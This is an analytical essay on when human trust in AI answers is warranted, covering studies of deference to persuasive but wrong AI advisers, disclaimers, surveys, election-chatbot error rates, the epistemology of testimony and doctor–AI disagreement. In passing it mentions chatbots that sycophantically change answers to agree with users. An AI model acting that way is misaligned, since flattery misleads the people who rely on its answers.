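By one test, people's trust in an AI system is more warranted the more it changes with the system's accuracy. This test shows whether trust responds to accuracy, but not whether it is at the right level. Someone who puts a system's accuracy at 99% when it is 90%, and at 89% when it is 80%, adjusts by the right amount but overrates the system both times.

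*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments that come close to this test, and finds that people need feedback to tell good advisers from bad ones. In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. About half then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each. For the first four questions, the adviser either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

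When students learned the right answer after each conversation, 67% of those whose adviser had been accurate gave in to the adviser on the last question, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had been inaccurate. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, trust was largely warranted only when students received feedback.

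The 67% figure also shows that warranted trust can lead to overreliance. These students had good evidence that their adviser was accurate, and most of them gave up a correct answer on its advice. People can learn from a system's record how often it is right, but not which of its answers are wrong.

The setting differed from ordinary use. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue as persuasively as possible for whichever answer they assigned, whereas a commercial chatbot's errors are usually unintended. The students also had little to lose. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where the user accepts some risk, so on their view the experiment may have measured persuasion more than trust.

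### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Long before chatbots, researchers were asking whether people trust machines too little or too much. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion. People who had seen an algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, often preferred a human forecaster even when the algorithm had done better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. People followed the same advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

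The two findings are compatible because the experiments gave people different information. Some participants had just seen a forecast go wrong, while others had only read the label "algorithm". According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is also often stronger among experts in the field, while appreciation is especially strong when the algorithm shows signs of expertise.

Either tendency can be reasonable. Giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's is sensible if the algorithm is more accurate, and an expert may be right to prefer her own judgement. Researchers can call either tendency an error only if they know how accurate the algorithm, the human adviser and the person receiving the advice are.

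Trust in AI and human advisers is harder to compare when the advisers converse, because they also make arguments. In the fourth experiment on consistently wrong advisers, people received advice from either a language model or another participant. They ended up agreeing with the model's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. The model's advantage probably came more from its arguments than from people's views about machines, such as algorithm appreciation. Its messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, though most of those with the AI adviser recognised it. About half of those with a human adviser wrongly thought they had an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the rest of that group.

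People also learned more from the AI adviser's record than from the human's. On the last question, an AI adviser that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right only twice persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which are too close to count as different. All of these people had feedback, so the result can't be extended to users who never learn the right answer. It is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed aversion to machines or a fixed appreciation of them.

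### Explanations, stated doubts and disclaimers

If users can't see a system's track record, its developers might still help them by providing explanations or confidence estimates with its answers. The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment that separated three features of a chatbot's answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This makes sense because a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Inconsistencies are a more useful clue because they are more likely to appear when the answer is wrong.

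Fluent explanations may also leave out uncertainty that the model could have expressed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers, calculated from the probabilities they assign to them, with the confidence of people who read their explanations. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers that someone is 70% sure of are correct. The models were much better calibrated than the people, who mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy.

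In their review, Raees and Papangelis report that showing users the model's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did two common kinds of explanation. Measures that made people think for themselves before accepting an answer did better, as did second opinions. Each of these conclusions rests on one or a few experiments.

Another experiment, also summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, asked 400 people to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam and estimate numbers from pictures. The researchers tried adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and giving answers that implied a conclusion without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more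 confident after deciding badly.

Overreliance can fall without any improvement in judgement, as the clerk who accepts labels at random illustrates. If a warning made him accept 60% of labels instead of 80%, he would accept 12 of the 20 wrong ones instead of 16. But he would also reject 32 right labels instead of 16, and would get 56 claims right instead of 68. If an explanation made him accept 90%, he would accept 18 wrong labels but get 74 claims right. Neither change would make him better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as in the break-even calculation for document summaries.

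### A more detailed warning about health chatbots

Most chatbots carry a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings would help people who use chatbots for health information. They recorded their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 US adults.

The 116 people in the comparison group saw only the short disclaimer. The other 384 first read cards that each described one risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards came in four versions, covering either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models work.

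All participants then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The replies were ChatGPT's, unedited. Participants then rated their trust in chatbots for health information on 11 items, such as whether they would feel comfortable acting on the information. They also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot or a search engine for five kinds of task, and how confident they were in deciding when to use a chatbot for health.

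People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 in the comparison group. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the comparison group would have trusted chatbots more than the average reader of the cards did. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

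The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 among those who had read them and 3.97 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they would now be more careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

The cards shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards search engines for medical questions and for help living with a health condition. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, the only task for which people preferred chatbots whether or not they had read the cards.

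In the comparison group, people who did worst on two questions about language models trusted chatbots most and were surest about when to use them. The cards narrowed both gaps. Only people who did well on the questions seemed to become more confident after reading the cards. These comparisons were exploratory, and two questions measure knowledge only roughly.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a way to correct misplaced trust. This may be right, especially for the people who knew least, but the experiment did not compare anyone's trust with a chatbot's accuracy, so a trust score of 2.73 could be further than 3.13 from the level that chatbots' accuracy justifies. The cards would fail Jacovi and colleagues' test in one respect, because the examples on them came from published lists of risks, not from tests of current chatbots, and would have been the same if chatbots had become twice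 as accurate. One participant complained that the AI in the examples "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used".

It's also unclear whether the cards should have raised confidence, since someone who learns that a chatbot's mistakes look just like its correct answers has good reason to be less sure when to rely on it. Zhou and colleagues accept that their question measured how sure people felt, not how well they decided. A follow-up could show people the cards, then give them a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accept.

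### Widespread use and limited trust

In surveys, many more people use AI than say they trust it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, in a project by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to its summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 66% used AI regularly and on purpose, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

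That figure may exaggerate the conflict, because the survey asked different people about different kinds of AI, including systems that help diagnose patients or choose job applicants. A person who writes emails with a chatbot every day could easily say she wouldn't trust AI to decide whom to hire.

Both use of AI and trust in it were higher in emerging economies (80% and 57%) than in advanced ones (58% and 39%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI. If so, trust partly reflects how useful AI is to people, not only how accurate they think it is.

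Three American surveys from 2026 show use growing while attitudes stay wary:

| Survey | Use | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February, 5,119 adults | 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 | 40% expect AI to affect society badly over 20 years, 16% expect it to do so well |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 2026 | Not reported | 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025; 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly |
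| Rutgers University, July, 5,154 adults | 72% have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024 | 46% are confident in AI to act in the public interest, almost unchanged |

The Pew figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Gallup figures from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and the Rutgers figures from *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Pew's and Rutgers' figures for AI use differ partly because they asked about different things. Rutgers also recruited from a non-random online panel, though it weighted the answers to match the population.

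These attitudes differ from trust in the accuracy of an answer, and the Gallup results suggest that people distinguish between the two. Since 2023, the share of Americans who think AI gives worse medical advice than people do has fallen by five percentage points, and the share who think it drives worse has fallen by seven. Over the last year of that period, more people came to see AI as harmful. People can think, without contradiction, that a technology is getting better at its tasks and worse for society. Young adults, who use AI more than older people, are also the most likely to expect harm from it.

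In the Rutgers data, the share of Democrats confident in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by summer 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. These opposite shifts clearly had little to do with how well AI works, since the systems are very unlikely to have got worse for Democrats while getting better for Republicans. Party politics probably changed how each group saw the companies and the government behind AI. That could be a good reason to change one's view of whose interests AI will serve, but not of whether a chatbot can read a blood test.

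Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to teach people much about it. Rutgers gave people 12 statements about AI to judge as accurate or inaccurate, and they got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing. Daily users got 49% right, though 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. People can use a chatbot well without knowing how it works, but if they also seldom learn which of its answers were wrong, more practice may only make them feel more competent.

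### One level of trust for very different products

Most of these surveys ask about "AI" in general, but accuracy can differ greatly between products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven AI products before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

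The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

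Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had run part of the test through an interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with answers from the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

A voter who assumed every chatbot had the average accuracy would expect about 86 correct answers in 100 from each. On election questions, she would trust Claude far too much and ChatGPT slightly too little. She couldn't easily tell, because a wrong deadline looks much like a right one. The test covered only questions about elections, so it doesn't show that Claude is the least accurate chatbot in general.

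An AI system's measured accuracy also depends on when it is tested and how accuracy is defined. In tests by States United, an American nonprofit that works on elections, the rate of verifiable factual errors fell between fall 2025 and winter 2026 from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google's AI. But ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of its answers about races for governor. Whether a voter could have trusted ChatGPT that winter therefore depended on whether she needed accurate statements or a complete list.

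### Is it inconsistent to use AI without trusting it?

Using AI is often not a sign of trusting its accuracy. Someone can ask a chatbot for ideas, or for a draft to rewrite, without relying on its answers, or rely on it only where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. In the Rutgers survey, 34% of Americans said they would let AI help with hiring decisions, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision. That distinction is sensible if a human reviewer catches some of the AI's mistakes.

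Some people have little choice about using AI. In the same survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires it. Nickel and Vaesen define trust as a willing form of reliance, so these workers may not trust AI at all. A person may also use a system she thinks is mediocre because the alternative is worse, for example when she can't get a doctor's appointment for a month.

People's use of AI conflicts with their distrust when they act on an answer without checking it, even though they think it is too likely to be wrong for what is at stake and they have a better option. The second experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes close to showing this. Students got no feedback, but those whose adviser had argued for wrong answers still rated it as wrong more often than the other students rated theirs, with an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale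 compared with 3.0. They had apparently noticed something, yet the two advisers persuaded students almost equally often on the last question, 89% and 90% of the time. This isn't clearly irrational, because the students had been very unsure about that question, and an adviser they doubt can seem better than a guess. In fact, the adviser that had always been wrong earlier was no better than a guess on the last question, where it argued for the right answer about half the time.

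Surveys that measure only people's general trust in AI and general use of it can't show how common such conflicts are. It would help to ask people about the last AI answer they acted on, including how likely they thought it was to be right, how much a mistake would have harmed them, and whether they checked it.

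## Is an AI system's answer expert testimony, and should it replace one's own judgement?

People learn most of what they know about history, medicine and one another from what others tell them. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony. A patient who asks a chatbot about her blood test gets an answer that looks just like a doctor's testimony. If it is testimony, whatever entitles her to believe a doctor may also entitle her to believe the chatbot. If it is also expert testimony, perhaps she should give up her own opinion when the two differ.

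### Why believe what people say?

Suppose a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night. You are clearly justified in believing her, but it is less clear that you would be justified in believing a stranger who said the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses these cases to introduce the main disagreement about testimony.

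Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, think that hearers need positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. On this view, when a friend tells you something, you remember that she is usually right and infer that she is right now. This explains why it would be foolish to believe a random blogger, but the requirement is hard to meet. A three-year-old hasn't checked enough of her parents' statements to have such reasons, yet she seems to learn from what they say. A traveller in a new country who asks a passer-by for directions knows almost nothing about him, but still seems justified in believing his answer.

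Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Reid thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe one another, and to sense when someone should not be believed. Jennifer Lackey objects with a story in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It contains what seems to be a report in English that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder would have no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational to believe it without knowing anything about how aliens write.

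On the assurance view, a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her and guarantees that it is true, and her guarantee is a reason to believe it beyond any evidence she gives you. Unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if someone left it by accident, an assurance must be intentional. Lackey replies that an eavesdropper seems to be no worse off. If your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears, nobody has assured Evelyn of anything. But if she knows your friend as well as you do, her belief is as well supported as yours. A defender could answer that only you have a right to complain if the shop is closed, but that right is not evidence that the shop is open.

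### Which of these views can cover an AI system?

Most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) points out that current AI systems probably have no intentions, so on those accounts their answers are not literally testimony.

People may still be able to learn from AI systems. In another of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher, Stella, tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She read this in textbooks and doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to gain knowledge from her. So a source need not believe what it passes on, if the route from the evidence to the hearer is good enough. But Stella intends to teach, and the scientists behind the textbooks presumably believed what they wrote.

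Some philosophers respond by changing the concepts. Ori Freiman has introduced the term "AI-testimony", and Rico Hauswald has revised the definition of an authority so that machines can qualify. Bell doubts that this helps much with deciding when to rely on a system, and would instead treat the system as if it were a human testifier for a particular question, while keeping track of the differences. This method is sensible, and the differences matter to each theory.

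Reductionism is the easiest view to extend to machines, because it already treats a speaker's word as a kind of evidence. But it rules out reasons that themselves rest on testimony, and nearly everything a lay user knows about a chatbot's accuracy comes from published tests, news reports or the company that sells it. A strict reductionist would have to say that very few patients are justified in believing a health chatbot, though a less strict one could let them rely on testimony from sources they know better than the chatbot.

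Reid based his case for believing testimony by default on human nature. A chatbot learns from human writing and may pick up some of its truthfulness, but developers also train chatbots on what users like. People are poor at sensing when to doubt a chatbot, too, because its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers. The first people to use chatbots were somewhat like the finder of the aliens' notebook, who knew little about the source. Users today know more, but if they trust a chatbot because of what they know, they are meeting the reductionists' requirement rather than believing by default.

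The assurance view can't cover an AI system that is unable to take responsibility for its answers. A company could give an assurance on its product's behalf, but the usual notice that AI can make mistakes disclaims responsibility instead. A hospital that tells patients its diagnostic software is sound does give an assurance, and patients can hold the hospital to it.

Another theory, testimonial reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if reliable processes produced both the message and the hearer's acceptance of it. The theory applies to machines with little change, but it has a weakness when the hearer can't tell who is reliable. For example, Rebecca might tell you that one road is jammed and Umar that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but you have no way of knowing this. Some versions of the theory imply that you are justified in believing only Rebecca, which critics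 find hard to accept. Someone choosing between two chatbots is in the same position. Even if the theory is right about knowledge, reliability that she can't detect doesn't help her decide which to believe.

### Scientists cannot check everything either

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) and "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists, like lay people, constantly believe things they can't check. Klincewicz, in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that for Hardwig much scientific knowledge has the form "B knows that A knows", where B does not have A's evidence. Hardwig thought the discovery of a fraud horrifies researchers because it forces each of them to admit how much of their own work rests on results they have neither the time nor the expertise to verify.

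According to Hardwig, either only the research community knows the result, or its individual members can know it even though trust in colleagues replaces part of their evidence. He also held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A physicist can accept a theorem because a respected mathematician has published a proof and other mathematicians have reviewed it. If nobody had ever followed the proof, those credentials would give the physicist little reason to accept the theorem.

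Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI systems cannot be trusted in the way scientists trust one another, because only people who can answer for what they do can be trusted in a moral sense. Many philosophers of science agree with Hardwig that collaborative research needs this kind of trust. Scientists count on colleagues not to fake data, do careless work or steal ideas. They limit the danger through training, peer review and records that let others check the work later, but each of these safeguards requires trust in the people who operate it.

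Scientists used to be able to rely on instruments without difficulty because someone on the team understood them and took responsibility for them. But the computation in many AI systems is too fast and complex for anyone to fully understand how it produced a result. Scientists who use these systems therefore depend on something that can't be held accountable and that no accountable person fully understands. Koskinen considers three responses: looking only at the system's reliability, treating the system as a quasi-agent, or treating the scientist and the system as one extended agent for which the scientist is responsible. She thinks all three conflict with the accepted view of trust in science.

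In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that some uncertainty is unavoidable even when humans do all the work, since any conclusion drawn from past cases can turn out to be wrong. Demanding full transparency from AI systems may therefore hold them to an unusually high standard. This is a good answer to the demand for transparency, but it leaves open who is accountable.

People can be accountable for testing a system without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, but they could still answer for their evidence that it worked. A research team can also answer for which images it tested a classifier on and whether it reported the failures. This would satisfy much of what Hardwig wanted, if test results are good evidence of how the system will perform later.

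### Instrument, expert or neither?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, doubts that test results are enough. Models that score equally well on the same test can behave very differently in use. Real data also contain so many kinds of unusual case that even a large test may miss important ones. Because nobody can read a model's general rules from its inner workings, scientists can rarely say in advance where it will fail.

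Duede then asks whether a deep learning model could be trusted for the same reasons as a scientific instrument or a computer simulation. A thermometer is reliable because a physical process connects its reading to the temperature. Galileo could improve his telescopes before anyone understood the optics well, because light passes through a given lens in the same way every time. A deep learning model runs on a physical computer, but its reliability depends on the mathematical function it has learned, which has no such direct connection to the world. A computer simulation is reliable because its steps carry out principles that scientists can state and defend, but nobody can state the principles behind a learned model in that way.

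Human experts are reliable when they have good reasons for what they claim, and other experts can examine those reasons. Duede argues that even if a model had reasons, its opacity would prevent anyone from examining them. Methods for explaining a single output show only how it would change if the input were slightly different. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but the justification is of a new kind, and it may come from studying models through observation and experiment, as scientists normally study the rest of the world.

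This argument is persuasive against relying on a single test score, but less so against relying on a record that continues to grow. A hospital that regularly compares its software's output with biopsy results can find out if the software fails on new kinds of patient. Duede was also writing about models that output a prediction or a label, whereas chatbots now write out reasons that an expert can judge. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how it was found. A patient who can't assess the reasons gains little from them.

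Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities that the systems lack. But a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking can form with it a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows her software's weaknesses might qualify, but a patient with a chatbot probably would not, because on this account neither the patient nor the chatbot understands the medicine.

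A patient with a narrow factual question does not need a source that understands the answer, so the difference between an expert and an authority matters. An expert must meet some general standard, while an authority only has to be much better placed to answer than the person asking. A medical student can be an authority for her grandfather without being an expert.

That distinction is central to an exchange between two papers. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) criticises the argument that lay people should trust AI systems as they trust human experts because both are "black boxes" to them. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both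 an instrument and an expert.

Majszak and Sartori seem right that a machine could be an authority for someone. But while a patient can't follow her cardiologist's reasoning, another cardiologist can, and that protects her even if she never asks for a second opinion. If nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, she loses that protection and needs better evidence from testing to make up for it.

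### Should an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons?

The idea that an authority's word can replace other reasons comes from the philosophy of law. Joseph Raz argued that when two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, her decision is supposed to settle what they should do by replacing the considerations they were arguing about. He called this pre-emption. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that it inspired Linda Zagzebski's view of belief, on which an authority's testimony gives a person a reason that, in Zagzebski's words, "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them".

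The main argument for pre-emption is that if a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers. Whenever you let your own opinion change the result, you risk replacing a better answer with a worse one.

Lackey objects that pre-emption would justify someone in believing a generally reliable pastor who says that women are inherently inferior to men, because the person's own reasons for thinking otherwise would no longer count. Some defenders of pre-emption reply that evidence about the source still counts, so a shocking claim could lead the person to question the pastor's authority. This reply helps, but the person can recognise the claim as shocking only by consulting the reasons they were supposed to have set aside.

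In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that the objections to pre-emption are more serious when the authority is a machine. Users may assume that a very accurate system has already considered everything they know, even though it had no access to some of it. Systems that decide what people see can also reinforce misplaced trust in ways that are hard to notice. And if a doctor discards her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict, she has no reasoning left to support her decision.

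Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which a system's answer is a strong reason that users combine with their other reasons. By default, they should defer to a system that has earned the status of an authority. They should withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
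- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks that few current systems have earned this status. Some narrow programs for reading medical images come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question unusual results.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because a user who finds none of the four exceptions follows the system's recommendation under both. The exceptions don't specify how strong a user's independent reasons must be, but arithmetic can help determine this.

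### When a doctor and a system disagree

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and an AI system does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more or less likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

| | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is right | 760 | 40 |
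| Doctor is wrong | 190 | 10 |

They disagree in 230 cases, and the system is right in 190 of them, so the probability that the system is right when they disagree is 190/230, or about 0.83.

The doctor gets 950 cases right if she always follows the system, 800 if she always follows her own judgement, and about 875 if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree. This illustrates the track-record argument and shows why deferring in half of the disagreements is worse than deferring in all of them.

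But on the total-evidence view, a doctor who disagrees with the system and has nothing else to go on should side with it every time rather than toss a coin, because it is right in 83% of those cases. A doctor who follows pre-emption will also side with the system, but she will be overconfident. Because she has discarded her own opinion, she will be 95% sure of the system's answer even when she disagreed with it. The system is wrong in 17% of those cases, more than three times as often as she thinks. If a further test is worth doing whenever the chance of error is above 10%, she will skip tests that she should order.

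A supporter of pre-emption could say that the doctor's disagreement still counts because it is evidence about how reliable the system is in this case. But a supporter who says this gives up most of what made pre-emption distinctive.

To override the system, the doctor needs evidence beyond what the system's answer and her own first judgement already reflect. The odds are 190 to 40, or 4.75 to 1, against her, so the new evidence has to be more than 4.75 times as likely to turn up when she is right as when she is wrong. If it is ten times as likely, the chance that she is right rises to 68%. To be 90% sure, she needs evidence about 43 times as likely to turn up when she is right. Finding that someone has uploaded another patient's scan would be strong enough evidence, unlike a vague sense that the patient looks well.

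Someone with no medical judgement of her own starts from odds of 19 to 1 in the system's favour, so she needs even stronger evidence to overrule it. But patients often know things a system doesn't, such as whether they took a supplement before a blood test. A patient using a chatbot can add the missing fact and ask again. She should state it neutrally, because a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer just to agree with her.

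Overriding the system can improve results if the doctor does it rarely and in the right cases. Suppose that in 30 of the 230 disagreements she has new evidence, and that she is right in 20 of those. If she overrides the system only in these 30 cases, she gets 960 right instead of 950. If she becomes too confident and overrides it in 100 cases, the total falls to 920, even if those include 35 of the 40 in which she is right. The total-evidence view is better in principle, but pre-emption may be better advice for someone who can't tell strong evidence from weak.

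### Which way they disagree

The figure of 0.83 is an average over both kinds of disagreement. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and that the system and the doctor are each as accurate with ill patients as with healthy ones. The system will flag an illness that the doctor doesn't see in 55 patients, but only 19 of them (about 35%) will be ill. It will clear 175 patients whom the doctor thinks are ill, and 171 of them (about 98%) will be healthy.

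A doctor who knows that the illness is uncommon therefore has a good reason to doubt the system's alarms, but under pre-emption she would have to set that reason aside. She should still investigate the alarms, because a 35% chance of a serious illness is far too high to ignore.

### When both make the same mistakes

Errors are often not independent. A medical system trained on doctors' diagnoses can learn their mistakes. The next table keeps the doctor at 80% and the system at 95%, and changes only how often both are wrong about the same case.

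| Cases in 1,000 where both are wrong | Disagreements | System is right when they disagree | Shared answer is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 (independent errors) | 230 | 83% | 99% |
| 30 | 190 | 89% | 96% |
| 50 | 150 | 100% | 94% |

The more their errors overlap, the more the doctor should defer when they disagree. If she makes every mistake the system makes, she is never right when they disagree. But the overlap also makes their agreement less reassuring. In the last row, an answer they share is slightly less likely to be right than the system's answers in general. A patient who is reassured when her doctor and a chatbot give the same explanation may have learned very little from their agreement, particularly if the doctor also consulted a chatbot.

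Overlapping errors also affect second opinions. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a rule proposed by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, under which another doctor decides when the first doctor and the system disagree. If their errors are independent, a second doctor who is right 80% of the time would side with the first in 70 of the 230 disagreements, and the system would be right in 38 of those 70. Following the rule would give 944 correct answers in 1,000, slightly fewer than always following the system, and would take 230 extra consultations. If the two doctors trained together and make similar mistakes, the rule would do worse. A second opinion is still useful for finding the 70 cases that are almost evenly balanced and may need another test.

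### Disagreements without a single right answer

Pozzi and colleagues object more generally to treating every disagreement as a question of who knows best. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor recommends close monitoring without drugs. Blood thinners can prevent a dangerous clot but also cause serious bleeding, and clinical guidelines don't settle which option is better for this kind of patient.

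The system's recommendation draws on how similar patients fared. The doctor can also see that the patient is stable, and has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. Each could be partly right, or both could be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues argue that people should first work out what kind of disagreement they have, because deferring, overruling and asking for a second opinion each suit only some cases.

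This limits how useful the 95% figure is. A system can be right 95% of the time about whether a scan shows a clot, but it makes much less sense to say so about whether this patient should accept a higher risk of bleeding for a lower risk of another clot, since the answer depends partly on which the patient fears more. The doctor could reasonably defer to the system on the scan but not on the treatment. She also has to be able to explain the choice to the patient, which she can't do if her only reason is that the system recommended it.

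### Does deferring weaken people's skills?

Overriding a system is useful only while doctors can still recognise when it is wrong. Lange worries that experts who always defer to the system will gradually lose this ability, and argues that following the total-evidence view preserves it by keeping them involved.

The best-known evidence that such a loss can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. In a 2025 study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The share of patients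 in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

If the change is real, doctors working without AI found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 once they had become used to having it. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 105 fewer patients per 1,000. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed during those months, such as the workload, could have contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have paid less attention without the AI's prompts, which would be easier to reverse.

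These results are a problem for Lange's argument that staying involved protects people's skills. The AI only highlighted possible growths, and the doctors still steered the camera and decided what to remove. They were roughly following the total-evidence view, and their unaided performance seems to have fallen anyway. Doctors may need to form a judgement before they see the system's, or do some of their work without the system.

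A loss of skill would matter less if the system were always available and much better than the doctor. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. But a less skilled doctor is also worse at catching the system's mistakes. If the doctor in the earlier example fell from 80% accuracy to 70%, with errors still independent, she would disagree with the system in 320 cases instead of 230, but catch only 35 of its mistakes instead of 40. The system would be right in 89% of their disagreements, so she would have more reason to defer and would get less practice at judging for herself.

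## How can someone who cannot check an answer tell whether the system deserves belief?

How far a doctor should defer to a system depends on how often each of them is right, but a patient reading a chatbot's answer rarely knows how often it is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the same problem with human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other could have good reason to believe one of them without learning enough to judge the subject herself.

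Goldman compares a novice to a juror who didn't see the crime. The juror can't test two eyewitnesses' stories against her own memory, but she can find out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice in a similar way: the experts' arguments, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, their track records, and whether other experts agree with them. All five are available for AI systems, though some are much weaker than they are for people.

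### The arguments

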